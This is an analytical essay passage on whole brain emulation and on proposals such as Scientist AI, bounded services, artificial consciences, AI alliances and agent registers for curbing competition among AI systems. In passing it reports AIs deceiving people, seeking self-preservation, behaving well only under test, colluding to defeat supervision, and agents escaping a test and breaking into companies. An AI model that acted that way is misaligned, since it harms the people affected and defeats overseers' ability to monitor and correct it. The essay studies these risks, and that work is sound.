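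*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It argues that an inaccurate copy might behave like somebody drunk or insane, and that even a perfect one would probably be no more trustworthy than an AI, because engineers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have tested it far more. That comparison is debatable. Engineers could also record every signal in an emulation, though they might not understand the signals. People also have thousands of years of experience in judging human character, though none of it involves people who can copy themselves.

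### Safety pacts

Once an emulation altered its own mind, its earlier test results would no longer be much use. Bostrom's safety pacts are meant for this situation. Suppose an emulation called Ana wants to install a module that improves her planning. She first saves a copy of herself and gives a trusted friend the power to restore it. She then lives with the module for three months. If she stops seeing people and talks only about acquiring hardware, the friend can bring back the old Ana, even if the new one is content and asks to stay as she is.

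The new Ana may well object, because restoring the old copy would erase three months of her life and she may no longer want what the old Ana wanted. So the pact works only if she can't cancel her friend's power and the module hasn't made her clever enough to talk the friend out of using it. Pacts therefore suit small improvements better than large ones.

But small changes can add up when each new version appoints the next overseer. If an emulation spends an hour a day with friends and every overseer accepts a 1% cut in that time, 100 cuts would reduce it to 22 minutes. If a fresh copy of the original judged each change instead, it would object as soon as the total cut exceeded 1%. That would stop the drift, but it might also block improvements that the original knew too little to appreciate.

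Pacts would also slow people down. An emulation that tries out each change for three months can make four a year, while a reckless competitor might make fifty. The pact would protect the careful emulation from its own mistakes but not from that competitor, unless a law required everyone to have a pact.

### Partial brain emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that real emulations would be worth having, but objects to what researchers would produce on the way. Researchers will probably emulate small brains before large ones, and a neuron's fast signals before its slow changes. They will therefore first produce partial brain emulations, meaning software or knowledge that reproduces some capacities of a brain without reproducing a whole person. One might be a model of a single neuron that stayed accurate over long periods. It would never speak or think,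 but if it captured how neurons learn, an AI company might use the same method to build a more capable machine.

According to the essay, if partial emulations had no powerful abilities, the project would still be far from emulating a person. If they did have such abilities, AI companies would take them and could use them without copying anything that makes people humane. The author, who disclaims expertise in neuroscience, concludes that solving nearly all of the problem would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad.

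As an invented example, suppose full success has a value of 9 and partial success has a value of −1. If *p* is the chance of full success, and the project otherwise ends in partial success, its expected value is 9*p* − (1 − *p*). This is −0.5 when *p* is 5%, zero when *p* is 10%, and 1 when *p* is 20%. A project that gets nowhere does neither good nor harm, so a 2% chance of full success could still be enough if the chance of partial success were only 8%. The result depends heavily on how much damage partial success would do.

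A project could try to keep its discoveries secret, but the essay's author thinks research on this scale would be almost impossible to contain for many years. It could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but anyone with the tools to copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Or it could settle for a frozen emulation, which cannot learn, but the author doubts that this would be much more useful than a language model.

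Some researchers would use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge of the brain, adjusting the unknown parts of a model until the whole performed well. The author thinks this would make matters worse, because it is easier to find a part that works than one that works the way a human brain does. The model might resemble a person for half a minute and then become steadily more alien. The more a project relied on this method, the less reason there would be to think it had copied human values.

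One commenter wanted to emulate flies, then mice, then small primates, checking each emulation against the living animal. This would at least give some warning, which Benjamin Hilton's 2022 article for 80,000 Hours also counts in favour of emulation. The commenter was confident that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence. The essayist replied that somebody else could take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times, and train it to do other things.

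The same commenter thought the danger hardly mattered, since AI companies were improving their systems quickly without help from neuroscience. The author answered that emulation can rescue people from AI only if human brains have some important ability that AI lacks. If so, a project that came close to emulating a person would already have put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes that emulations will outthink AI, but it is weaker if emulations are valuable because people can trust them, since a company racing to build a more capable machine would gain little from knowing what makes someone honest.

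### One transition or two

Bostrom considered a similar problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Research intended to produce emulations might instead lead to neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. He thought this could be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch.

Even if emulations came first, they or their employers would probably build AI more capable than any emulation. The world would then have to survive a second transition, from emulations to AI. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, that the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk, and that the later arrival of AI carries a risk *r*. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.9 × (1 − *r*), which is better than the 70% chance of surviving a direct transition to AI only if *r* is below about 22%. To offset the risk they add, emulations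 would have to reduce the risk from AI by about a quarter.

Emulations might achieve this, because fast ones could do years of safety research in a few months, and a society that had already adapted to one kind of machine mind might handle the next one better. But the calculation assumes that the research produces emulations. If it had only a 50% chance of doing so, and otherwise led to neuromorphic AI with a 40% risk of catastrophe, *r* would have to be below about 11% for the project to reduce the overall risk.

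### What a map of the brain would reveal

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, would make advanced AI safer. In the discussion of the essay, a defender of this position argued that the cortex runs a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that an AI company would want to copy that algorithm. On this view, a connectome is only a snapshot, so it might in principle show what an animal knew but would do little to explain how the animal learned it. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so a company would probably learn little new about the cortex from a wiring map of the whole mouse brain.

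The same defender expected a map to be much more informative about innate drives. These depend on what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, which consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons with very different jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing 3,000 would take 300 years. A connectome could show which ones to study first. If researchers learned how the brain produces compassion, they might be able to give an AI something like it. Because a machine can be very capable without being kind, AI companies would have less use for this knowledge.

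The essay's author conceded some points about connectomics but doubted that it would help much with safety, and thought that publishing a connectome would make partial emulations significantly easier to build. The author mainly hoped to delay advanced AI, so even a little help to AI companies counted heavily against a project. The defender of connectomics thought nobody could delay advanced AI forever and wanted to start slow work now, including a basic human connectome that might be ready in 2040 or 2050. Both agreed that a project aimed at a complete human emulation would create dangerous abilities before it succeeded, so the case for mapping brains gives little support to emulating people.

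### How much the research would speed up AI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Its author used the AI model Claude extensively for the writing and the rough calculations, so the figures need more checking than a careful published estimate would.

The calculation multiplies two guesses. The first is that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, with a range from 1% to 10%. The memo reviewed the main advances in deep learning and found few that clearly came from studying the brain, and almost none in the previous five years. The second guess is that $100 million equals about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to four days. One table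 labels these figures as days for every year until advanced AI arrives. But by the memo's reasoning they are totals, because a longer wait would also mean more neuroscience spending, and the $100 million would be a smaller share of it.

This calculation answers the worry about a modest grant better than the worry about a project that nearly succeeds. A human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars, and at the same rate, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about two and a half months. The calculation also treats emulation research as average neuroscience, whereas the essay argues that a successful project would have to discover exactly what AI companies lack. The memo includes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years, but attributes only a small share of it to the project. If $100 million had even a 2% chance of causing such a breakthrough by itself,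 the expected effect would be about five weeks. Nobody has good evidence for the 2% figure, but the one-day estimate is right only if 2% is far too high.

### Whether emulations could arrive in time

The first human brain emulation will probably arrive after AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. Maximilian Schons, writing for Asimov Press, thought that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, with a human one following by the late 2040s. He called these forecasts optimistic and made them conditional on first emulating a brain of under a million neurons. He also said that the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation worldwide. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably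 within five to ten. It adds that Schons seems to be forecasting a generic brain that can't learn, not a copy of a particular person.

Some people hope that a crash programme could be much faster. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work* records Anders Sandberg and others debating one such plan. They discussed barcoding as a possible obstacle. This method maps connections by giving each neuron its own genetic label and then reading the labels with a sequencing machine. To map a human brain this way, researchers would have to infect all 86 billion neurons with viruses while the person was alive. Nobody has yet used the method to map every synapse in a whole brain.

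AGI could do much of the thinking needed for emulation, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. The memo gives these times for a well-funded effort that begins once AGI exists:

| Step | Why it takes time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change | Each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature | 3–12 |
| Emulate a mouse and check it | Each error found means another round of work | 2–4 |
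| Scan a human brain | Technicians must treat, slice and image the tissue | 2–4 |

The steps add up to seven to 20 months, and most have to happen in order. The author thinks six months is barely possible if almost everything works the first time, but expects the process to take more than a year. The figure in the memo's summary is several years. If the world changes as fast after AGI as many people expect, even a year could be a very long delay.

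The scan would take about 190,000 machine-years with electron microscopes and cost around $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until its synapses are visible under cheaper light microscopes. This might reduce the cost to about $4 billion, but only if engineers can combine the best existing way of preparing tissue with much faster optics. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 of these microscopes.

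### What an emulation would cost to run

The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents of hardware. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and one newer chip may count as several H100-equivalents. Most of this hardware would be needed for memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and storing about 20 bytes for each would take 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would fill more than 40,000 of them.

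The lower figure of 10,000 assumes that programmers could delete most of the weakest synapses without harming the emulation, which nobody has shown. The whole range assumes a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which saves computation because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second. A simpler program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second might need 400,000 to a million chips. The range also assumes that fairly simple model neurons, with some rules for learning added, are detailed enough. If the emulation had to model each cell's chemistry in more detail, it could need many more chips.

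At $2 an hour for each chip, an emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour to run. The middle estimate is $40,000, and since an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thought would cost at least $8,000. Running one for a year would cost about $350 million, whereas Hanson's example of a business staffed with copies assumed hardware at $1 a year. If the price halved every two years, it would take 15 years to fall to $200 an hour, roughly what a senior professional costs, and about 57 years to reach Hanson's figure. A way of compressing emulations could speed this up considerably, though the memo expresses doubt that a compressed mind would stay faithful for months or years.

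If these estimates are roughly right, the first large populations of machine minds will be AI systems, and emulations will be too few and too expensive to compete with them. The wage collapse Hanson describes could still happen, but it would affect AI agents and the people they replace. Emulations would make sense mainly where it mattered that the mind had once been a particular person.

The memo describes one situation in which emulations might reduce the danger from AI, where governments agree to stop AI development and the agreement lasts until emulations are ready. It puts the chance that such an agreement holds and emulations are useful at about 1%. In that case, having emulations before the agreement collapsed might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Spending $100 million now would have only about a 0.3% chance of getting emulations ready in time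 when they would otherwise have been too late. Multiplying the three figures gives a reduction in risk of three in a million.

That result measures the value of starting early rather than of having emulations, and all its numbers are guesses. But it shows how much the plan depends on politics. Koene preferred emulation partly because he thought safe AI would require an unrealistic amount of global cooperation, yet emulations are unlikely to come first unless the world cooperates to hold AI back.

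## What AI designs and institutions could keep competition in check?

The first large machine populations will probably consist of AI systems, so most current proposals try to change those systems or the markets they compete in. The proposals can be compared by what each would change, who would have to adopt it, and whether a competitor could gain by refusing. Even a perfectly safe design can fail if competitors gain by refusing it, much as a country that taxed growth on its own would shrink relative to its neighbours.

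### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, thinks developers should stop combining intelligence with agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI". One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. For example, a doctor might ask whether a new drug caused a patient's rash. The system would weigh the theories that fit the patient's records, give a probability, such as 30%, and explain its answer, but it would not try to get the patient off the drug.

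Today's chatbots learn to imitate people and to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues argue that both kinds of training can produce AIs that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They propose training a different system, Scientist AI, only to estimate how likely each answer is to be true.

Even a system that only makes predictions could learn to influence events. For example, a forecast that one party will win could make that outcome more likely by discouraging the other party's voters, and training that rewarded accuracy would reward this too. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to keep the effects of the system's own forecasts out of its training. Users could also ask the system what would happen in a world where it didn't exist.

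Proponents of Scientist AI expect it to become safer with more computing power. Its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which AIs became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. But Scientist AI is still a research plan, and the guarantee holds strictly only with unlimited computing power. Any real system would be an approximation, and nobody knows how much computing power would make it good enough.

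Bengio and colleagues hope it would help scientists find new medicines and help researchers build more intelligent AIs safely. It could also act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. If an agent was about to delete old files, for example, the guardrail would estimate the chance that this would cause serious harm, such as wiping a hospital's records, and block the deletion if the chance was above a limit people had set.

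A laboratory can use a research tool without any agreement with the others, but a guardrail protects the public only if everyone who runs dangerous agents uses one. Guardrails also block some harmless actions. If one in 10,000 of an agent's proposed actions is seriously harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, then out of a million proposals it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones and almost 10,000 harmless ones. A company that sees about a hundred false alarms for every real one will be tempted to loosen the limit, especially since a competitor without a guardrail gets about 1% more done.

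### Why customers might still prefer agents

In a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AIs that only give advice would lose to AIs that act. Somebody has to read the advice and carry it out, which is slow. An adviser can list flights to Rome, but an agent can book one and rebook if the airline cancels it overnight. Branwen added that agents can become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

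Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They write that competition between companies and countries is already selecting for more autonomous AIs, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope Scientist AI would make coordination easier, because governments will be more willing to restrict dangerous agents if they can get most of the benefits another way. That seems plausible for medicine, where the main obstacle is often that nobody understands a disease. It is much less plausible for businesses such as delivery companies, which need someone or something to dispatch vans as well as answer questions.

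It would also be easy to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Its owner could ask what to do this week to make the most money, do it, report the results, and ask again. A short program could run this loop without the owner. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary AI agents in much the same way, as a language model combined with a conventional program that keeps it running and on task. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the danger and say that preventing it will take guardrails on the system's answers, tight security and laws. The design therefore reduces the risk that an AI develops goals by accident, but does little by itself to stop people who want to build an agent.

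### Bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested a different way to avoid general agents. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge, another test the design, and another estimate the price. Some services would develop new services. Together, the services could do almost anything people asked, although none would have long-term plans of its own.

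Drexler thought this would also weaken the case for building a general agent. AI research consists of many bounded tasks, so companies could automate it without an agent that improves itself. If a dangerous agent appeared, people could defend themselves with services of similar ability.

Developments since 2019 have partly matched what he described. Companies increasingly build large systems out of smaller components. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AIs to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies work together. Tomašev and colleagues mention COALESCE, a framework that lets an agent compare the cost of doing part of a job itself with the cost of hiring a specialist. But an agent is in charge of the job, and a few general models do much of the work that separate specialists might have done. Bengio and colleagues say the leading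 companies are now concentrating on general agents. COALESCE also makes agents more like the emulations in Bostrom's first scenario, which outsource one mental function after another.

A collection of narrow systems might still be unsafe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that several agents could each carry out one harmless-looking step in making a dangerous chemical. It adds that undesirable goals might emerge from large numbers of simple systems, though it calls this speculative and the process poorly understood.

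Any developer could decide to sell only bounded services, but it might lose customers by doing so. Suppose a job needs 100 hours of computing, and the service has to stop after each hour so that a person can spend six minutes checking its work. The checks add only ten hours. But if the person works eight hours a day, the job takes almost 14 working days, while an agent that never stops finishes in just over four days. Customers would probably accept that delay for the design of a bridge, but not for a website.

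### Motives and constraints inside the machine

Since people will probably build agents anyway, Hendrycks looks for ways to make them behave better. He suggests giving an AI a "moral parliament". The AI would simulate a debate between delegates for different moral theories and follow the result. Each theory would get seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be correct. Utilitarian delegates, who want the most well-being in total, might propose replacing humanity with digital minds that use resources more efficiently. Kantian delegates would never agree to kill anyone, but in Hendrycks's example they don't much mind whether people are happy. The two groups could agree to leave people alive and make their lives as good as possible.

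This bargain depends on how the seats are divided. In Hendrycks's example, utilitarians get 40% of them, so they need allies. With 51%, they could outvote everyone else unless the rules protected minorities. Whoever assigned the seats would have a great deal of power.

He also suggests an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks the actions an agent is considering and removes the immoral ones. Unlike a reward for good behaviour, it still works when nobody is watching. In 2021 he and his colleagues tested one on agents playing text adventure games, and the agents behaved less immorally without scoring much worse. Other networks could inspect the agent's internal workings for signs of deception.

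Hendrycks doubts that any of these measures would be enough. An AI might behave well only during tests, like the diesel engines that Volkswagen programmed to run more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. A lie detector wouldn't catch an AI that had deceived itself into believing a dangerous plan was safe, and selection could favour such AIs because they pass. He illustrates self-deception with a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field, presumably in good faith.

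A developer can give an AI a conscience without anyone's permission, but a rival can leave it out and profit from the actions it would have blocked. Companies might keep a conscience that blocks only rare and terrible actions, because they would lose little business by it. They would lose more with one that stopped a sales agent from exaggerating, so they would probably drop that kind first.

### Alliances of AIs

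Hendrycks thinks the best defence against a selfish AI may be a group of other AIs. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that people in small societies often band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Hendrycks hopes AIs with different goals could do the same, with human help. He calls such an alliance an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.

An alliance deals with refusal better than a safer design does. An AI that attacks others faces all of them at once, so it gains nothing as long as they are stronger together. But they could easily lose that advantage. If one AI controls 40% of all computing power and the rest is spread among many others, the alliance has 60% if everyone joins. If a third of the others stay neutral, it has only 40%, the same as the single AI. An AI could also outgrow the alliance without breaking any rules.

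The allies might turn on people too. Methods that use one AI to supervise another depend on the two having different aims, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports very little research on whether such methods would survive collusion. Hendrycks would therefore like AIs to need people. He compares this to coral, which shelters the algae living inside it and receives up to 90% of the organic matter they produce. People could try to build AIs that work properly only if humans are doing well. But advanced AIs would run more efficiently without this requirement, and he expects selection to eventually produce AIs that get around it.

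### Rules for companies and governments

Some researchers would rather regulate the people and firms that use AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes requiring human oversight, limiting what AIs may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. The table also includes four measures from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

| Measure | What it changes | Who must adopt it | What a competitor gains by refusing |
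|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of critical decisions | Which decisions AIs make alone | Governments, one industry at a time | Faster decisions |
| Limits on AIs owning assets | Who receives the income from AI | Governments | Investment from countries with stricter rules |
| Progressive tax on AI revenue | How fast AI firms grow, and who gets the money | Governments | A lower tax bill |
| Automatic trading halts | How far an error spreads before people can react | Exchanges | Very little, since a halt stops everyone on the exchange |
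| Ways to undo an agent's actions | How long mistakes last | Banks, shops and other platforms | Quicker final sales |
| Reports of accidents | What firms learn from each other's failures | Most developers | A better reputation |
| Liability for harm | How much it costs to be careless | Courts and parliaments | Lower insurance costs |

Kulveit and colleagues call limits on AI influence mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs a firm, the more the firm can gain by evading it. If only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least control. A trading halt avoids this problem because it stops everyone on the exchange at once.

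If a government used the tax on AI revenue to support people without jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want to strengthen people's influence directly, with faster democratic processes, laws people can understand, and AI delegates that negotiate for them.

Delegates are unusual among these measures because each person can adopt one alone and benefits from doing so. Anyone who refused would be at a disadvantage. But delegates might favour people who can afford better ones. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study of a simulated market for AI agents, found that some models were much easier to manipulate than others, and that performance gaps widened as the market became more complex. If the best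 delegates were expensive, they would speed up the concentration of wealth. Governments could subsidise access, but this would give them some influence over the delegates meant to keep them accountable.

Companies will provide some of what is needed without any law. They have a reason to pay for a shared communication protocol, for example, because it makes every firm's agents more useful. A public record of accidents also helps everyone, but it embarrasses whichever company reports first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that companies will provide too few measures like this. Companies might also need to test their agents together, which could reveal trade secrets, so the paper suggests that governments help coordinate these tests.

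Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The measures they list would delay it, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with the time.

### Markets built for AI agents

Tomašev and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, want people to design markets for AI agents before such markets develop on their own. They call a set of linked agent markets a "sandbox economy", and call it permeable if events inside it easily affect the ordinary economy. Without deliberate design, they expect the sandbox economy to be huge and very permeable.

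Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a warning. Automated trading helped push the main American share index down by about 9%, mostly within minutes, before prices recovered. If agents used their own currency, and regulators limited how quickly anyone could exchange it for dollars, a similar crash among agents would do less damage to people's savings. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, since agents have to deliver something to somebody outside it. They also say that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is. Any bank that offered quicker exchange would win customers, so a limit would last only if every bank had to follow it.

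Their most ambitious idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone's agent would receive the same budget to bid for computing power, data and quick service. By Dworkin's test, the result is fair if nobody would rather have what someone else bought. Suppose Ana's agent buys a lot of cheap computing time at night to make films, while Ben's agent buys a little during the day because he wants instant answers. If neither would swap, the result passes the test, even though they bought different things.

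Giving people a new budget every month would change what Bostrom calls the fitness function. A person whose agent earned nothing would still get a share of the computing power, however productive everyone else became. But budgets must go to people, not copies, or whoever made the most copies would collect the most. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human being, for example by scanning the person's iris. Emulations have no irises, so a society with emulations would need another test.

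Equal budgets would not produce equal results, because more capable agents would bid more skilfully. The auction also covers only the resources that somebody puts into it. A company that owns a data centre can make more money by selling its computing power to the highest bidder, so a government would have to buy the shared resources or make companies contribute them.

### How a register of agents would work

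Tomašev and colleagues also discuss a more practical rule, which would make it illegal to trade with an unregistered agent. For example, a firm that wants its agent to buy and sell spare parts would register the agent and accept legal responsibility for it. An approved marketplace would then give the agent a digital certificate with a signature that is hard to forge. Before each sale, the buyer's agent would check this certificate, which might also show how many sales the firm's agent has completed. With a method called a zero-knowledge proof, the firm's agent could also prove that it had enough money for a purchase without revealing how much it had.

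Software monitors the market for fraud. If it finds something suspicious, it can freeze a payment at once, and a second automated system gathers the evidence. People review only the most serious or unusual cases, because no human staff could follow millions of trades a minute. A regulator can cancel an agent's certificate, after which no registered agent may deal with that agent.

This would stop cheating from spreading if the expected penalty were larger than the gain. Suppose a firm earns 100 a week with an honest agent and 110 with a dishonest one. If regulators catch the firm cheating, it has to stop trading for 20 weeks, which costs it 2,000 in honest earnings. Cheating brings in only an extra 10 a week, so even fairly poor enforcement would make honesty more profitable, as long as the chance of getting caught is above 0.5% a week.

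But if the firm can register a new agent the next day, it loses only one day's earnings, about 14, and cheating pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 70% a week. The ban therefore has to apply to the firm, and to its owners if they try to start another firm. A register that lists only software would achieve almost nothing, because a firm can rename its software in seconds.

A competitor's gain from staying outside the register depends on how many others have joined. Suppose an unregistered agent saves on fees and checks, so it would earn 110 a week if it could trade with everyone, while a registered agent would earn 100. If registered agents make up 80% of the market and trade only with each other, they earn 80 each, and an outsider earns 22. But if only 20% have registered, a registered agent earns 20 and an outsider earns 88. Registration becomes the better choice at about 52%.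 Below that level, firms have a reason to leave, so a voluntary register would probably collapse unless a government or a few very large companies brought in enough members at the start. Above it, firms have a reason to stay, so the rule would need little outside enforcement, unlike most of the other proposals.

Even with a register, it might be unclear who should pay for an accident. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that a court may hold neither the developer nor the user liable if neither could reasonably have expected what the agent did. If several agents cause harm together, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed. In similar cases, courts sometimes let the victim recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible, who can then claim from the others. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and treat a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, as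 the law treats a company. Either rule would give firms a reason to check their trading partners, since a careful firm could end up paying for a careless one that had gone bankrupt.

The register would do nothing about harm outside the market. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Those agents weren't trying to trade with anyone. The register also wouldn't slow down an honest agent that gave up everything except work, because it punishes only agents that break rules. Whoever ran the register could exclude anyone from much of the economy, and a bad government could abuse that power.

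### Attempts to slow the race in 2026

Between July and early October 2026, AI companies and governments announced several steps towards slower or safer competition, but none legally requires anyone to slow down.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate pause. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, as Nolan explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, including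 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By early August there were 1,324, and Willison (2026) noted that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

Companies may ask for help slowing down, even though they could do it themselves, because a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Axios compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 1. Each company gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4 instead of 8.

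A fine of more than 3 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in every case, but only if inspectors always caught the company that raced. If they caught it half the time, the fine would have to be more than 6, and if they caught it one time in ten, more than 30, which is three times as much as a company could gain. Better tools for detecting secret training runs could therefore make an agreement possible where bigger penalties could not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast after the break-ins that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI had already paused its own training, but a pause by one company leaves its competitors free to catch up.

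On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with three proposals. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The companies could withdraw these promises.

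Evaluators are the easiest of the three to adopt because they need not slow a company down much. Coordinating on speed is much harder. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break American antitrust law, so they would probably want government approval first. They would also need nearly everyone to join. Three days after the essay appeared, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, which suggests that he preferred to leave such decisions to each company.

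On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Auditors could still put pressure on companies by publishing their findings, since customers and investors might avoid a company that failed. But a company could pass every audit and still race its competitors, because the accord addresses how companies manage risk, not how fast they develop AI.

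The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The agreement sets no limits on either country, so neither could gain by breaking it.

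Talks like these can lead to stronger agreements. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, which limited no weapons, and less than two months later they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, mainly because they could not agree on inspections. Each side could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away but might mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. Training an AI in a data centre is more like an underground test, so a treaty to limit it would probably need the kind of inspections that the two governments could not agree on in 1963.
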